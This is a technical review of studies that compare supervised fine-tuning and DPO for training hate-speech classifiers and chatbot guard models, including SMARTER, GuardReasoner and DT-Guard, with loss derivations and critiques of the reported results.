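Fact-checkers also found the posts hard to label. When a second fact-checker in India labelled a post without seeing the first label, the two agreed only 39.6 percent of the time (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04), and for dangerous speech only 5.3 percent of the time. Each post was first labelled by the fact-checker who found it, so a model that matches those labels much more often than a second fact-checker does may partly have learned the first fact-checkers' habits.

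### The experiment

After removing duplicates, Mahajan and Rangaswamy had 4,933 Indian posts. They used 3,156 for SFT, 790 for DPO and 987 for testing, with similar proportions of the three classes in each set. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered with a single digit for the class. A version that also learned to write justifications did worse, so they trained on labels alone.

For each of the 790 DPO posts, the chosen output was the human label, and the rejected output was the wrong label that the fine-tuned model gave the highest probability. The table shows F1 scores in percent. In the "before" column, the model wrote a justification before its label, which helped it when it had no training on the task.

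| Class | Test posts | Before fine-tuning | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 411 | 63.01 | 74.85 | 75.02 |
| Exclusionary | 279 | 26.08 | 52.37 | 50.19 |
| Dangerous | 297 | 14.20 | 81.33 | 80.00 |
| Macro-F1 | 987 | 34.43 | 69.52 | 68.40 |

SFT doubled the score. DPO then barely changed the score on derogatory speech and lowered it on the other two classes, mostly on exclusionary speech, which was already the hardest class.

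The drop is too small to show that DPO did harm. On 987 posts, a score near 70 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparing two models on the same posts is more precise, but if the score were plain accuracy, a drop of 1.1 points would be a net loss of only about 11 posts. That would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on about 30 posts or fewer, and Mahajan and Rangaswamy do not report that number. They also report only one DPO run on one model, without its beta or learning rate, so other settings might have done better.

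There were few pairs, and the model probably learned nothing from many of them. If it did as well on the 790 posts as on the test set, it already judged roughly seven in ten correctly. Some developers of guard models select hard cases for DPO, but Mahajan and Rangaswamy did not.

The experiment favoured DPO in one respect, because the model had not seen the 790 posts during SFT and so DPO gave it a quarter more labelled data. Performance still did not improve. The experiment did not include a model that continued SFT on the same 790 posts, so it is unclear whether DPO failed to make use of helpful labels or the model had little left to learn from them.

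Fine-tuned Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters all scored between 65.6 and 69.5 percent, and combining their answers gave at most 70.4 percent. The best model in the study, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, reached 71.65 percent. The scores may be this close because the labels were too unreliable for any method to do much better.

### What a pair of labels contains

Even with better labels, there was little reason to expect much from DPO. Take a verdict with only two possible labels. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the right one, so that the wrong one gets 1 − *p*. The log-odds *ℓ* are the logarithm of the ratio between them, and *ℓ_ref* is the same quantity for the reference model. For a single post, the two losses are

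$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(\ell), \qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big), \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first is the SFT loss, −log *p*, written in terms of the log-odds. The second is the DPO loss from the previous section, because the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected labels differ by *ℓ*. Both are the logistic loss, the standard loss for training a two-way classifier, but DPO first subtracts the reference model's log-odds and multiplies the difference by beta.

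The only human input in either formula is which label is right, so pairing it with a wrong label adds no information. Rafailov and colleagues called DPO's objective "a simple classification loss". *C2-DPO* (2025) extends this view to related methods. In its framework, IPO amounts to training on soft labels that assign about 62 percent to the chosen output and 38 percent to the rejected one.

The two losses do differ in which posts they emphasise. The slope of each loss with respect to *ℓ* measures how hard training pushes the model towards the right label:

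$$\text{SFT: } 1-p, \qquad \text{DPO: } \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\ell-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

When DPO starts, *ℓ* equals *ℓ_ref*, so the DPO push is beta divided by two for every post, or 0.05 with beta at 0.1.

| Starting probability of the right label | Verdict | SFT push | DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.05 | 0.05 |

SFT's update is twelve times as large for the post the model gets wrong as for the one it gets right. DPO's updates for the two posts start out equal. A higher learning rate can make up for DPO's smaller updates overall, but it cannot restore the difference between the posts. That difference is not always an advantage, because some of the labels the model disagrees with will be wrong, and SFT makes its largest updates toward those labels.

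DPO's push also fades slowly, halving only once the log-odds have risen by about 11. By then, a model that initially gave the right label a probability of 0.95 gives it one above 0.999999. Long training can thus make a moderator far more certain without changing its verdicts.

The Indian data has three labels, so each preference pair leaves one out. If a post is dangerous and the rejected label is "exclusionary", the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of those two labels, not on "derogatory". SFT pushes down both wrong labels, each in proportion to its probability. Choosing the most likely wrong label as the rejected output makes DPO target the mistake the model was closest to making, but SFT already pushes that label down the most.

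DPO has shown some gains when models output more than a label. In *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), a model filled in a checklist of signs of polarising language before giving its label. In one example, the model missed a polarising post after SFT but caught it after DPO. However, it marked four signs as present, while the human annotation listed only two of them. *SMARTER* (2025) reports more general gains from DPO on toxic posts with paired explanations.

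### Is DPO unsuited to classification?

Mahajan and Rangaswamy explain their result differently. They conclude that DPO adds nothing to SFT for classifying text because DPO's design is better suited to style and preferences in generated text than to telling classes apart. The equations above are evidence against this explanation, since DPO on two labels is itself a way of training a classifier. If the explanation were right, DPO should also be bad at learning labels on its own, but two experiments from 2026 suggest that it is not.

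In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen response and the other label was the rejected one. With 283,011 training examples, accuracy was 89.87 percent for SFT alone, 89.46 percent for DPO alone and 90.05 percent for SFT followed by DPO. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gaps may be due to chance. Feng and Yang think DPO could do without SFT here because the preference signal closely resembles the supervised one. The resemblance may be even closer than usual, because the loss printed in their paper leaves out the reference model. With two labels, that loss becomes −log *σ*(*βℓ*), which differs from the SFT loss only in beta.

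*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open chat model, separately with SFT and DPO on the same data. On sorting news articles by topic, the model's accuracy rose from 85.63 percent to 90.42 percent with SFT and 89.53 percent with DPO. On three other tasks with a fixed set of answers, DPO scored between 0.2 and 2 points lower than SFT. A model can evidently learn labels through DPO, but neither experiment gives a reason to prefer it to SFT.

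### Cases where DPO did better

Two studies do report large gains from pairs of labels. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on the same training examples. One task used an explicit rule that a passage describes a urinary tract infection if it mentions both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. The other two used real patient messages, which a doctor had sorted by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The table gives F1 scores.

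| Task | Model | Before | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Urinary infection | Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Who should reply | Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Who should reply | Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Urgency | Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Urgency | Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The paper gives both figures for Mistral's SFT score on who should reply. DPO's gains were statistically significant for both models on that task, and for Llama on urgency. Sorting messages by a doctor's judgement is closer to moderation than applying the infection rule, so these results are the best evidence that DPO can help with classification.

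Savage and colleagues suggest that DPO allows deeper comprehension because it trains on wrong answers as well as right ones. This is doubtful for a choice between two labels, because SFT also makes the wrong label less likely. More likely, the model had not finished learning the task during SFT. SFT had barely changed Llama's score on who should reply, and DPO then gave the model another round of training on the same messages. However, Savage and colleagues had trained until the error on validation data levelled off. A second round of SFT from the same checkpoint would have settled the question, but they did not report one.

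An earlier version of the work, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), included a task on which neither method helped significantly. The models had to distinguish between three causes of low blood sodium using only laboratory values, and F1 started at 0.18.

The other large gain comes from finance. Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2025), in *FinDPO*, trained Llama 3 8B to label financial text as positive, negative or neutral. They describe the method as alignment with human preferences, but nobody compared outputs. The chosen output was the dataset's label, and the rejected output was the model's own answer if that was wrong, or a random wrong label if that answer was right.

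The DPO model beat an SFT version of the same base model on all three test sets. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes in proportion to their size, was 0.865 against 0.829 on news sentences labelled by experts and 0.872 against 0.850 on tweets. The gap was much larger on news articles labelled by a GPT model, the only test set with machine-made labels, where the DPO model scored 0.833 against 0.708. The paper gives the training settings for the DPO model but not for the SFT one, so weaker SFT could account for part of the gap.

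### Certainty without accuracy

The finance model also shows how extreme a model's probabilities can become because DPO's push fades slowly. It always gave its chosen label a probability of 1.0 and the other two labels zero, so Iacovides and colleagues had to rescale its outputs to get usable scores.

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, saw a milder version of this in a 100-million-parameter model that answers medical exam questions. They paired each correct answer with the incorrect ones and ran DPO after SFT, with beta at 0.1. The average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers grew by a factor of 5.2, from 0.10 to 0.54, but average accuracy rose only from 37.0 to 38.4 percent. They conclude that DPO strengthened distinctions the model could already make and added little new knowledge.

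Xie and colleagues measured the effect with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the four tasks with fixed answers, the error was between 0.01 and 0.04 after SFT and between 0.10 and 0.17 after DPO. The original chat model, which had already been through reinforcement learning, was worse than either, at 0.13 to 0.20. In this case, the overconfidence was therefore present before DPO, which removed much less of it than SFT did.

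For a platform, this can matter more than a one-point difference in macro-F1. A moderation model that reports 55 percent confidence in its label for the bicycle post can pass the post to a human reviewer. If it reports near certainty on every post, the platform cannot use its confidence to decide which posts a person should see.

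## Training on explanations of right and wrong labels: SMARTER

Mahajan and Rangaswamy saw no improvement from DPO on pairs of bare labels. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé also built their preference pairs from labels, but each output contained an explanation as well as a label. They presented their method, *SMARTER*, at the ACL conference in July 2026. With 256 posts per class, DPO raised macro-F1 by 5 to 8 points over SFT on the same posts.

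### How the model writes its own pairs

The researchers used two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and COT-T5-XL (T5 for short). T5 has 3 billion parameters, and its developers had trained it on 1.8 million examples with step-by-step explanations.

Both models began with SFT on *HateCOT* (Nghiem and Daumé, 2024), a collection of over 52,000 samples with explained labels. Nghiem and Daumé had merged eight datasets of offensive speech and used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to expand the human annotations into explanations. The models therefore had a good deal of related training before the training on "small data" described below.

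Next came SFT on a few posts from the target task, again with explanations by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model learned to write a short explanation first and the label after it. There were three tasks:

- HateXplain has posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, labelled normal, offensive or hate.
- Latent Hate has tweets labelled not hate, implicit hate or explicit hate.
- Implicit Hate sorts the implicit tweets into six types, such as irony, threats, and stereotypes and misinformation.

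The researchers used 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 posts per class. The largest size totals 768 posts for each three-label task and 1,536 for Implicit Hate.

The model then generated the explanations used for DPO. Suppose the bicycle post is in the Latent Hate training data with the human label "implicit hate". The researchers' prompt gives the model the post, one label and that label's definition, and asks why the post deserves the label. They repeat this for every label, including the wrong ones. Language models tend to go along with whatever a prompt suggests. This is usually a fault, but here it produces an explanation for each label. The explanations in this table are invented.

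| Label in the prompt | Explanation | Use in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | The post hints that families from over the border steal, without saying so. | Chosen |
| Not hate | The post advises neighbours to look after their bicycles and insults nobody. | Rejected |
| Explicit hate | The post openly accuses the new families of theft. | Rejected |

SMARTER pairs each wrong explanation, followed by its label, with the right one. A post with three possible labels gives two pairs, and a post with six gives five. With 256 posts per class, there are 1,536 pairs for each three-label task and 7,680 for Implicit Hate, which has six labels. DPO then trains the SFT model further on these pairs, with beta set to 0.1.

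The human label alone determines which output is chosen, and nobody compares the two explanations. If the human label is "implicit hate", the output arguing for that label is chosen, even if the model gave a weak argument for it and a strong one for "not hate".

### The scores

The table gives macro-F1 at 256 posts per class. The last column is for models trained on all the available data to give labels without explanations.

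| Task | Model | SFT | SFT and DPO | Labels only, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Llama | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| HateXplain | T5 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Latent Hate | Llama | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Latent Hate | T5 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Implicit Hate | Llama | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Implicit Hate | T5 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

These gains are much larger than the change in the Indian experiment and are unlikely to be due to chance. The test sets have 400 posts per class for the three-label tasks and 150 per class for Implicit Hate. If the scores were plain accuracy, the smallest gain would mean about 60 more correct posts out of 1,200, which would be statistically significant even if the two models' errors were unrelated. The researchers report only one score for each setting, so the effect of a different training sample is unknown, but all six comparisons show a gain.

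With 128 posts per class or fewer, DPO raised 20 of 24 scores, left three unchanged and lowered one. The score that fell was T5's on Latent Hate at 16 posts per class, from 0.47 to 0.46. The unchanged scores were T5's on HateXplain at 32 posts per class, and Llama's on Latent Hate at 64 and Implicit Hate at 32. The largest relative gain was T5's on Implicit Hate at 64, from 0.44 to 0.55.

On HateXplain, Llama's score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 to 0.64, and only the second increase isolates the DPO stage. The 0.52 is from the off-the-shelf model answering without an explanation. Before the model reached 0.58, the researchers had changed the answer format and trained it on both HateCOT and the 768 posts, so the first increase has at least three possible causes.

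Llama with DPO beat the model trained on the full data on only one of the three tasks. It did so on Latent Hate with 7 percent of the data, but SFT on explanations had already beaten the full-data model there, by 0.64 to 0.62. The small training sets were also balanced between the classes, as the test set was, which may have helped. On the other two tasks, Llama trained on the full set of plain labels scored 7 or 8 points higher than Llama with DPO. For Implicit Hate, the small training set was more than half the size of the full one. SMARTER puts it at 57 percent, but also states that half of the 4,153 tweets went to training, which would make it 74 percent. SMARTER did not test DPO on top of full-data training, so it provides no evidence that a platform with thousands of labels would gain from adding DPO.

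Baselines also vary between papers. Nghiem and Daumé had earlier trained the same T5 model with SFT on 256 explained posts per class from Implicit Hate and got 0.56, against 0.52 in *SMARTER*. When they trained it on all the labels without explanations, it scored 0.38, against 0.64 in *SMARTER*. An older Llama model with 13 billion parameters reached 0.64 on HateXplain with SFT alone, while the newer 8-billion-parameter model reached that score only with DPO. The data splits were not identical, so these comparisons are loose, but they suggest that better SFT or a larger model might have produced part of DPO's gain over SFT.

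As another alternative, the researchers prompted a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat from 2025, with 16 examples per class and no extra training. Over three draws of examples, it averaged 0.62 on HateXplain, 0.60 on Latent Hate and 0.40 on Implicit Hate. Llama trained with SFT and DPO on 16 posts per class scored 0.57, 0.54 and 0.41 on the same datasets.

### Evaluators compare the explanations

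The researchers also had 14 crowdworkers in the United States compare Llama's and T5's explanations of HateXplain posts. Both models had been trained with SFT and DPO on 128 posts per class. The researchers asked the workers to choose the explanation that was clearer, better reasoned and closer to the label's definition.

The researchers gave both models the correct label and asked them to justify it, because a preference between two explanations means little if one of them defends the wrong label. The models did so for 342 of 384 posts, but on the other 42 their labels still did not match. A majority vote decided each comparison.

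| Correct label | Preferred T5 | Preferred Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 73 |
| Offensive | 63 | 64 |
| Hate | 54 | 63 |

Evaluators preferred Llama's explanations by about three to one on normal posts, but had no clear preference on offensive or hateful ones. Explaining why a post is acceptable may be harder, because there is no insult to point to.

The study compares two models that had both been through DPO. Nobody compared either model's explanations from before and after DPO, so the study cannot show whether DPO improved them. Nghiem and Daumé did make that comparison for SFT, using 50 posts per model and five crowdworkers per post. Explanations written after SFT received 75 percent of the votes for T5, 56 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama and 54 percent for the 13-billion-parameter one. SFT clearly helped T5, which was the weakest of the three at writing explanations,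 but the 54 percent result could be due to chance.

The researchers could have used the 342 votes as preference pairs that record more than a label, but they did not train on them. The votes led them to test next whether one model could adopt the other's way of explaining.

### Training each model on the other's explanations

After training on 128 posts per class, Llama and T5 each wrote explanations for another 128 per class that neither had seen, again with the correct label supplied. The researchers then trained each model further on the other's explanations, first with SFT and then with DPO. The last column shows each model's score after training on 256 posts per class without the other's explanations.

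| Task | Model | Start (128) | SFT on the other's explanations | DPO after that | Alone (256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | T5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| HateXplain | Llama | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Latent Hate | T5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Latent Hate | Llama | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Implicit Hate | T5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Implicit Hate | Llama | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

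When followed by DPO, training on Llama's explanations improved T5's performance on every task, and T5 beat Llama's best score on HateXplain and Implicit Hate. Llama always did worse with T5's explanations than without them. On HateXplain, much of its loss was on normal posts, where evaluators had found T5's explanations weakest. Llama recognised 69 percent of normal posts after training alone, but only 43 percent after training on T5's explanations. A platform using the latter model would flag many more acceptable posts.

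Explanation quality is harder to judge because the researchers did not repeat the human study after this stage. A classifier they trained to tell the two models' explanations apart showed that SFT was enough to move most of a model's explanations into the other's style. They did not test whether evaluators would like T5's explanations better in Llama's style.

One published example shows that a model's style and judgement can change together. The dataset labels a tweet attacking diversity as implicit hate. Llama originally labelled it correctly, with an explanation that described the tweet's wording as coded. After training on T5's explanations, Llama produced a shorter explanation that described the tweet as merely expressing a belief, and changed the label to "not hate".

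The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, check whether each explanation supported the label that followed it, and found that 96 to nearly 100 percent did. Outright contradictions were rare but became more common after the cross-training, rising for Llama from 1.2 to 3.6 percent on HateXplain and from 0.4 to 2.8 percent on Implicit Hate. In one, Llama explained why a post met the definition of hate speech and then labelled it "normal". One researcher marked 150 cases independently and agreed with GPT-4o-mini almost every time. However, an explanation that supports its label is weak evidence that the label is right, because the method relies on models being able to write consistent explanations for wrong labels.

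### What caused the gain

The gain from DPO could come from the explanation format, from additional training text or from the contrast between right and wrong explanations.

Explaining before labelling cannot account for the result alone, because the SFT models did it too. It is unclear how much this format contributes, because the researchers trained no label-only model on the same 768 posts. In Nghiem and Daumé's earlier tests, asking untrained Llama models to explain first helped on HateXplain but hurt on Latent Hate.

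Format and contrast may matter together, however. When a model explains first, the probability of a verdict *v* for a post *x* is a sum over all the explanations *e* it might write:

$$p(v\mid x) = \sum_e p(e\mid x)\,p(v\mid x,e)$$

The consistency check suggests that the second factor is usually close to one or zero, which means the explanation nearly determines the verdict. To change the model's verdicts, training therefore has to change which explanations it tends to write. With bare labels, SFT already makes the wrong labels less likely. With explanations, SFT makes one good argument about the bicycle post more likely and countless other texts slightly less likely, most of them nonsense that the model would never have written. It does not single out the tempting argument that the post is only advice about bicycles. DPO lowers the probability of that argument directly, because the rejected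 output contains it in the model's own words. This would explain why DPO helped here and not with bare labels.

The argument is weaker if the explanations just restate the labels at greater length. Several published explanations for "not hate" begin by repeating that label's definition almost word for word. Those opening words effectively give the label, so DPO on the explanation may differ little from DPO on the label.

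Of the possible reasons for DPO's gains, the first stage does least to rule out additional training text. DPO usually went through the posts three more times, with a newly written explanation of the right label for each post. The researchers did not report the obvious control, which is to continue SFT on those chosen explanations for as long as DPO ran. When they ran DPO on pairs from only half the posts, Llama still scored 0.62 on HateXplain, but T5 stayed at its SFT score on both HateXplain and Implicit Hate. More pairs generally gave better results, which would be expected whether the gains came from the extra text or from DPO itself.

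The cross-training comes closest to the missing control, because its SFT stage used new explanations of right labels for new posts. Over the six rows of the table, that SFT changed macro-F1 by an average of 0.002, and DPO then added 0.025. This suggests that DPO's gain came from the contrast between explanations of right and wrong labels, rather than from the additional text. But the explanations came from a different model, in some cases the weaker one, and DPO always had the advantage of being applied after SFT.

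The researchers also tested KTO, which learns from single outputs marked desirable or undesirable, on Llama with the same explanations, unpaired. It scored 0.58 on HateXplain, 0.63 on Latent Hate and 0.53 on Implicit Hate, against 0.58, 0.64 and 0.53 for SFT. These scores show no real change on any of the tasks, although the researchers describe a notable reduction on the last two. They hypothesize that DPO's direct contrast lets the model learn from its own mistakes, while single marks are too weak a signal for distinguishing similar labels.

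KTO may have had poor settings. For each post, the researchers trained it on one desirable explanation and two undesirable ones, or five undesirable ones on Implicit Hate. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for the software they used, recommends reweighting such data so that the desirable examples have at least as much total weight as the undesirable ones. The software does not do this by default, and the researchers do not mention changing the weights. Their learning rate for KTO was also at the bottom of the range Hugging Face recommends, and 20 to 200 times lower than the rates they used for DPO on the same amount of data. A model whose scores stay within 0.01 of where they started may hardly have changed. However, the researchers tuned their settings on validation data, and DPO at only twice KTO's learning rate had raised Llama's score on Implicit Hate by 5 points with 64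 posts per class.

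## Training guard models on their own right and wrong answers

The SMARTER researchers told their model which label to defend, so the rejected explanations could contain mistakes that it would never have made on its own. Several developers of guard models instead collect mistakes the model actually makes, by having it judge the same item several times and comparing each verdict with the item's label.

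Suppose a user asks a chatbot for ten more posts like the one about the bicycles, and the dataset labels the request harmful. In one rollout, the guard model might detect the hint of theft and answer "harmful". In another, it might interpret the request as neighbourhood advice and answer "harmless". As in SMARTER, the preference depends on which answer matches the label, so the first output is chosen and the second is rejected.

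Developers can also use rollouts for reinforcement learning, as *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes, but DPO needs them in pairs.

### GuardReasoner

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to reason before judging whether the user's prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot's answer is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused.

Their four source datasets had labels but no reasoning. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each prompt and answer with the correct labels, and asked it to write the reasoning steps leading to those labels. This produced 127,544 items with an average of 3.6 steps each. SFT on these items taught Llama models to write their reasoning before their verdicts. Because GPT-4o was given the labels, it wrote justifications for known verdicts, which may differ from the reasoning needed to reach a verdict without the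 labels.

The fine-tuned model then generated several answers for each training item. The researchers kept the hard cases, meaning items with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired one of each at random. To find more hard cases, they trained three further models on different parts of the data and added the hard cases from those models' answers. The final sets had about 23,000 pairs for the smallest model, 14,000 for the middle one and 15,000 for the largest. DPO initially gives easy and difficult items equal weight, so leaving out the easy ones concentrates training on those where the model is unsure.

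The researchers also weighted the pairs. With *m* as the DPO margin, the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad w = 1 + \mathrm{Norm}(k_{\mathrm{wrong}} - k_{\mathrm{right}},\ \gamma)$$

where *k_wrong* and *k_right* count the wrong and right rollouts for the item. Norm rescales the difference to lie between −*γ* and *γ*, and the researchers set *γ* to 0.2. If the model writes four rollouts per item and the rescaling is linear, the weights are as follows.

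| Right rollouts | Wrong rollouts | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | +2 | 1.2 |

The hardest items in the set count one and a half times as much as the easiest. This difference is mild, and the choice of items probably matters more. None of the ablation runs, which each leave out one part of the method, uses equal weights, so the effect of the formula is unknown. The formula could also strengthen the effect of labelling mistakes. If the label is wrong and the model judges the item sensibly three times out of four, the pair gets the highest weight and pushes the model towards the mistake.

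### What DPO added to GuardReasoner

GuardReasoner's 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 84.09 percent over the three tasks. Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model, scored 63.25, GPT-4o scored 78.62 when prompted to think step by step, and WildGuard, the best of the other open guard models, scored 81.96. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of DPO, because the models also differ in their training data and in whether they reason, but the ablation comes closer to isolating it.

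| Model size | SFT on labels | SFT on reasoning | SFT and DPO | Gain from DPO stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 74.71 | 81.01 | 81.98 | 0.97 |
| 3 billion | 72.74 | 81.94 | 82.61 | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 67.48 | 83.34 | 84.04 | 0.70 |

The DPO stage added less than one point at every model size. Training on pairs from the model's own rollouts alone added 0.52, 0.21 and 0.25 points, and the rest of the gain came from hard cases from the three extra models.

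For the smallest model, the whole gain came from detecting refusals, where F1 rose from 85.99 to 88.97. Its score on harmful prompts fell from 78.57 to 77.18 and its score on harmful answers rose by about the same amount, so on average DPO did not make it better at detecting harmful content. The two larger models improved on both harmful prompts and harmful answers, by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

The researchers report no repeat runs. Their tables give averages for the same finished models that differ by up to 0.23 points, so some of the gain could be noise. Chance is less likely to explain the whole gain, because models of all three sizes improved.

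A bigger problem is that the researchers added an SFT term with a weight of 2 to the DPO stage, to keep the model from collapsing, and set beta to only 0.01. When training starts, the DPO term raises the log-probability of the chosen output with a strength of beta divided by two, or 0.005. The smallest model's outputs average 254 tokens, so an SFT loss averaged over tokens has a strength of 2/254, or about 0.008. If the researchers averaged the loss this way, SFT did more than DPO to make right rollouts more likely. Only DPO directly made wrong rollouts less likely. The ablation does not include a run with the SFT term alone, which would have shown how much this mattered.

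Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, independently fine-tuned a model on GuardReasoner's data without the DPO stage. It reached an average F1 of 81.93, against 82.05 for the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner. Scores in Na's main comparison had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 across repeat runs, so the 0.12 gap could easily be chance.

Na's results also cast doubt on the larger gain from reasoning. The same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, after one pass through the data, averaged 81.42 with labels alone and 81.35 with reasoning. The GuardReasoner ablation gives 74.71 for labels alone, and its label-only scores fall as the models get bigger, which suggests a weak baseline. When Na sampled new reasoning from a guard and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5 percent of inputs, so the reasoning mostly seems to justify a verdict the model has already reached.

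### DT-Guard sorts items before training on them

GuardReasoner's DPO stage skips items that the model always gets wrong, although these are where it most needs to improve. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a July paper from the Chinese company Ant Group, trains its guard model on such items separately. The model has 4 billion parameters and outputs an intent (normal, risky or attack), a risk category and a safety verdict.

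After a first round of SFT, the model judges each training item three times. The number of right verdicts decides what happens next.

| Right verdicts | Group | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mastered | None |
| 1 or 2 | Unstable | DPO on right and wrong rollouts |
| 0 | Always failed | More SFT, with written reasoning |

The researchers first train on the items the model always fails, then run DPO on the unstable ones. An unstable item with two different wrong outputs can supply two preference pairs.

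Each DPO pair needs a chosen output and a rejected one. When all three of the model's rollouts for an item are wrong, none can be the chosen output. The researchers could borrow a correct answer from another model, but training might then only make the wrong rollout less likely, while the model still almost never wrote the borrowed answer. SFT is therefore the safer choice for these items. An item with three correct rollouts can't form a pair either, because it has no output to reject.

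Three rollouts give only a rough sorting. If the model has a probability *p* of judging an item correctly each time, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong rollout is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

A usable pair needs one right and one wrong answer to the same item. If the model answers correctly with probability *p*, three rollouts yield such a pair 75 percent of the time when *p* is 0.5, but only 27 percent of the time when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. An item that the model gets right one time in ten will produce three wrong answers 73 percent of the time, making it look like an item the model always gets wrong. With eight rollouts, the same item would yield a usable pair 57 percent of the time. More rollouts take more computation but produce more pairs for DPO.

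### Gains and false alarms in DT-Guard

DT-Guard's scores are averages over ten sets of prompts and seven sets of chatbot answers.

| Training so far | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of SFT | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Hard-case SFT added | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| DPO added | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

DPO raised DT-Guard's score by 1.4 points, twice what the larger GuardReasoner models gained. On prompts, it raised the score by 2.1 points. DPO also accounts for most of DT-Guard's lead over the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which averaged 0.858, about the same as DT-Guard after its first round of SFT.

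Some of DPO's gain repaired damage from the stage before it, as the scores on individual prompt sets show.

| Prompt set | First SFT | Hard-case SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| ToxicChat | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.697 |
| S-Eval | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.943 |
| Sorry-Bench | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.846 |

XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The score probably dropped because intensive training on missed harmful items made the model flag too much, but this is a guess, since the researchers report F1 without separate false-alarm rates. DPO then recovered most of the loss. Nearly half of DPO's total gain over the ten prompt sets came from XSTest and ToxicChat, but the finished model still scored lower on both than the model from the first round of SFT. On S-Eval and Sorry-Bench,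 DPO added to an earlier improvement.

Running DPO straight after the first round of SFT would have distinguished new gains from recovery of earlier losses. Another useful control would have been more SFT on the unstable items, with the model's correct rollouts as targets. The researchers argue that DPO suits these items better because the model can already produce the right answer and only needs to become consistent. That is plausible, but they report neither control and no repeat runs.

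The gain is more impressive because the DPO pairs contain written reasoning, while DT-Guard gives its verdicts without any, to save time. What it learned from the pairs had to carry over to a different output format, which does not happen automatically. In the first round of SFT, including reasoning for every item lowered the average from 0.856 to 0.828 when the model then had to answer without it. Including reasoning only for borderline items and about half of the rest raised the average to 0.860.

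A guard that screens all of a chatbot's traffic must raise very few false alarms, and averages such as F1 can hide poor performance at a low false-alarm rate. Na set each guard's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless items. The 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner then caught only 10.1 percent of harmful items, while a 395-million-parameter model that outputs labels without generating text caught 44.8 percent. Na attributes the gap to GuardReasoner's confidence scores, which cluster near zero and one and so rank doubtful items poorly.

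DPO can also make a model overconfident, but the overconfidence here may come from the reasoning. Once a model has written an argument for "harmful", it will almost always give that verdict with high confidence. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also warns that reasoning can raise a detector's accuracy while lowering the share of harmful items it catches when few false alarms are allowed.

### Other ways to find hard cases

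In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) trained a detector of social bias. A larger model first wrote reasoning for SFT, following detailed rules about what counts as bias. The fine-tuned model then wrote eight rollouts per text, and the researchers paired right ones with wrong ones for DPO. They call this stage reinforcement learning, although it uses the ordinary DPO loss. Their ablation separates DPO from SFT. They describe the improvement as significant but show it only in a bar chart without numbers, so its size is hard to judge.

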